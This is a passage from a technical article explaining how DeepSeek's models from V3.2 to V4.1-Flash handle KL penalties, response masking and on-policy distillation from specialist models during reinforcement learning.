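Like clipping, the mask does not limit slow drift over a whole run. The KL penalty still applies to masked responses and pulls the policy towards the reference model. The π_old in the mask is the probability that the sampling software reported, so the measure also includes small numerical differences between the sampling and training programs.

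Two more changes addressed mismatches of this kind by making training use the same top-p cut and the same expert subnetworks as sampling. The researchers considered the second change crucial for stability. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.1% on AIME 2025, and a variant trained only on reasoning reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because training used so many safeguards, these results can't show how much the corrected KL term contributed.

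### DeepSeek's practice in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports training specialists with GRPO, at settings close to those of the researchers' earlier work. It gives no KL coefficient, but it mentions reference models among the networks adapted to low-precision arithmetic, which suggests that the penalty was still in use.

The mixed stage of reinforcement learning disappeared, and on-policy distillation took its place. The model writes its own responses and learns to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten specialists, by minimising a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

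Σ_i w_i·KL(π_θ‖π_Ei)

Here π_Ei is specialist i and w_i is its importance. The KL formula is the same as in the penalty, but the KL is now the whole objective, and it pulls the model in training towards specialists that are better than it in their domains. A mathematics specialist can move as far from its starting point as necessary, and distillation then transfers what it learned to the shared model.

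This stage also avoids the choice between k1, k2 and k3 by computing the KL over the full vocabulary at every position. Earlier projects often used the log-ratio of the sampled token as its advantage, which amounts to k1 in the reward without the effects on later tokens. DeepSeek's researchers report that they changed this because that method makes the gradient noisy and often destabilises training. In the two-token example at p = 0.99, the full sum gives the correct gradient of 0.045 whichever token the policy samples. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every specialist's probabilities would take too much space. The software instead stores the output of each specialist's last hidden layer and rebuilds the probabilities when needed.

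The same calculation would work for GRPO's penalty, but it would require the reference model's full distribution at each position. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the calculation only for distillation.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps this recipe and uses more than 40 teachers in the final stage. According to the paper, DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms and focused on data and environments. Nearly all training was now asynchronous, so a single response could contain tokens from several versions of the policy. DeepSeek limited the share of old data and masked individual tokens from versions that were too old, whereas *DeepSeek-V3.2* had masked whole responses. This paper, too, omits the KL coefficient, so DeepSeek's publications don't indicate that it has abandoned the penalty or show how strong the penalty now is.
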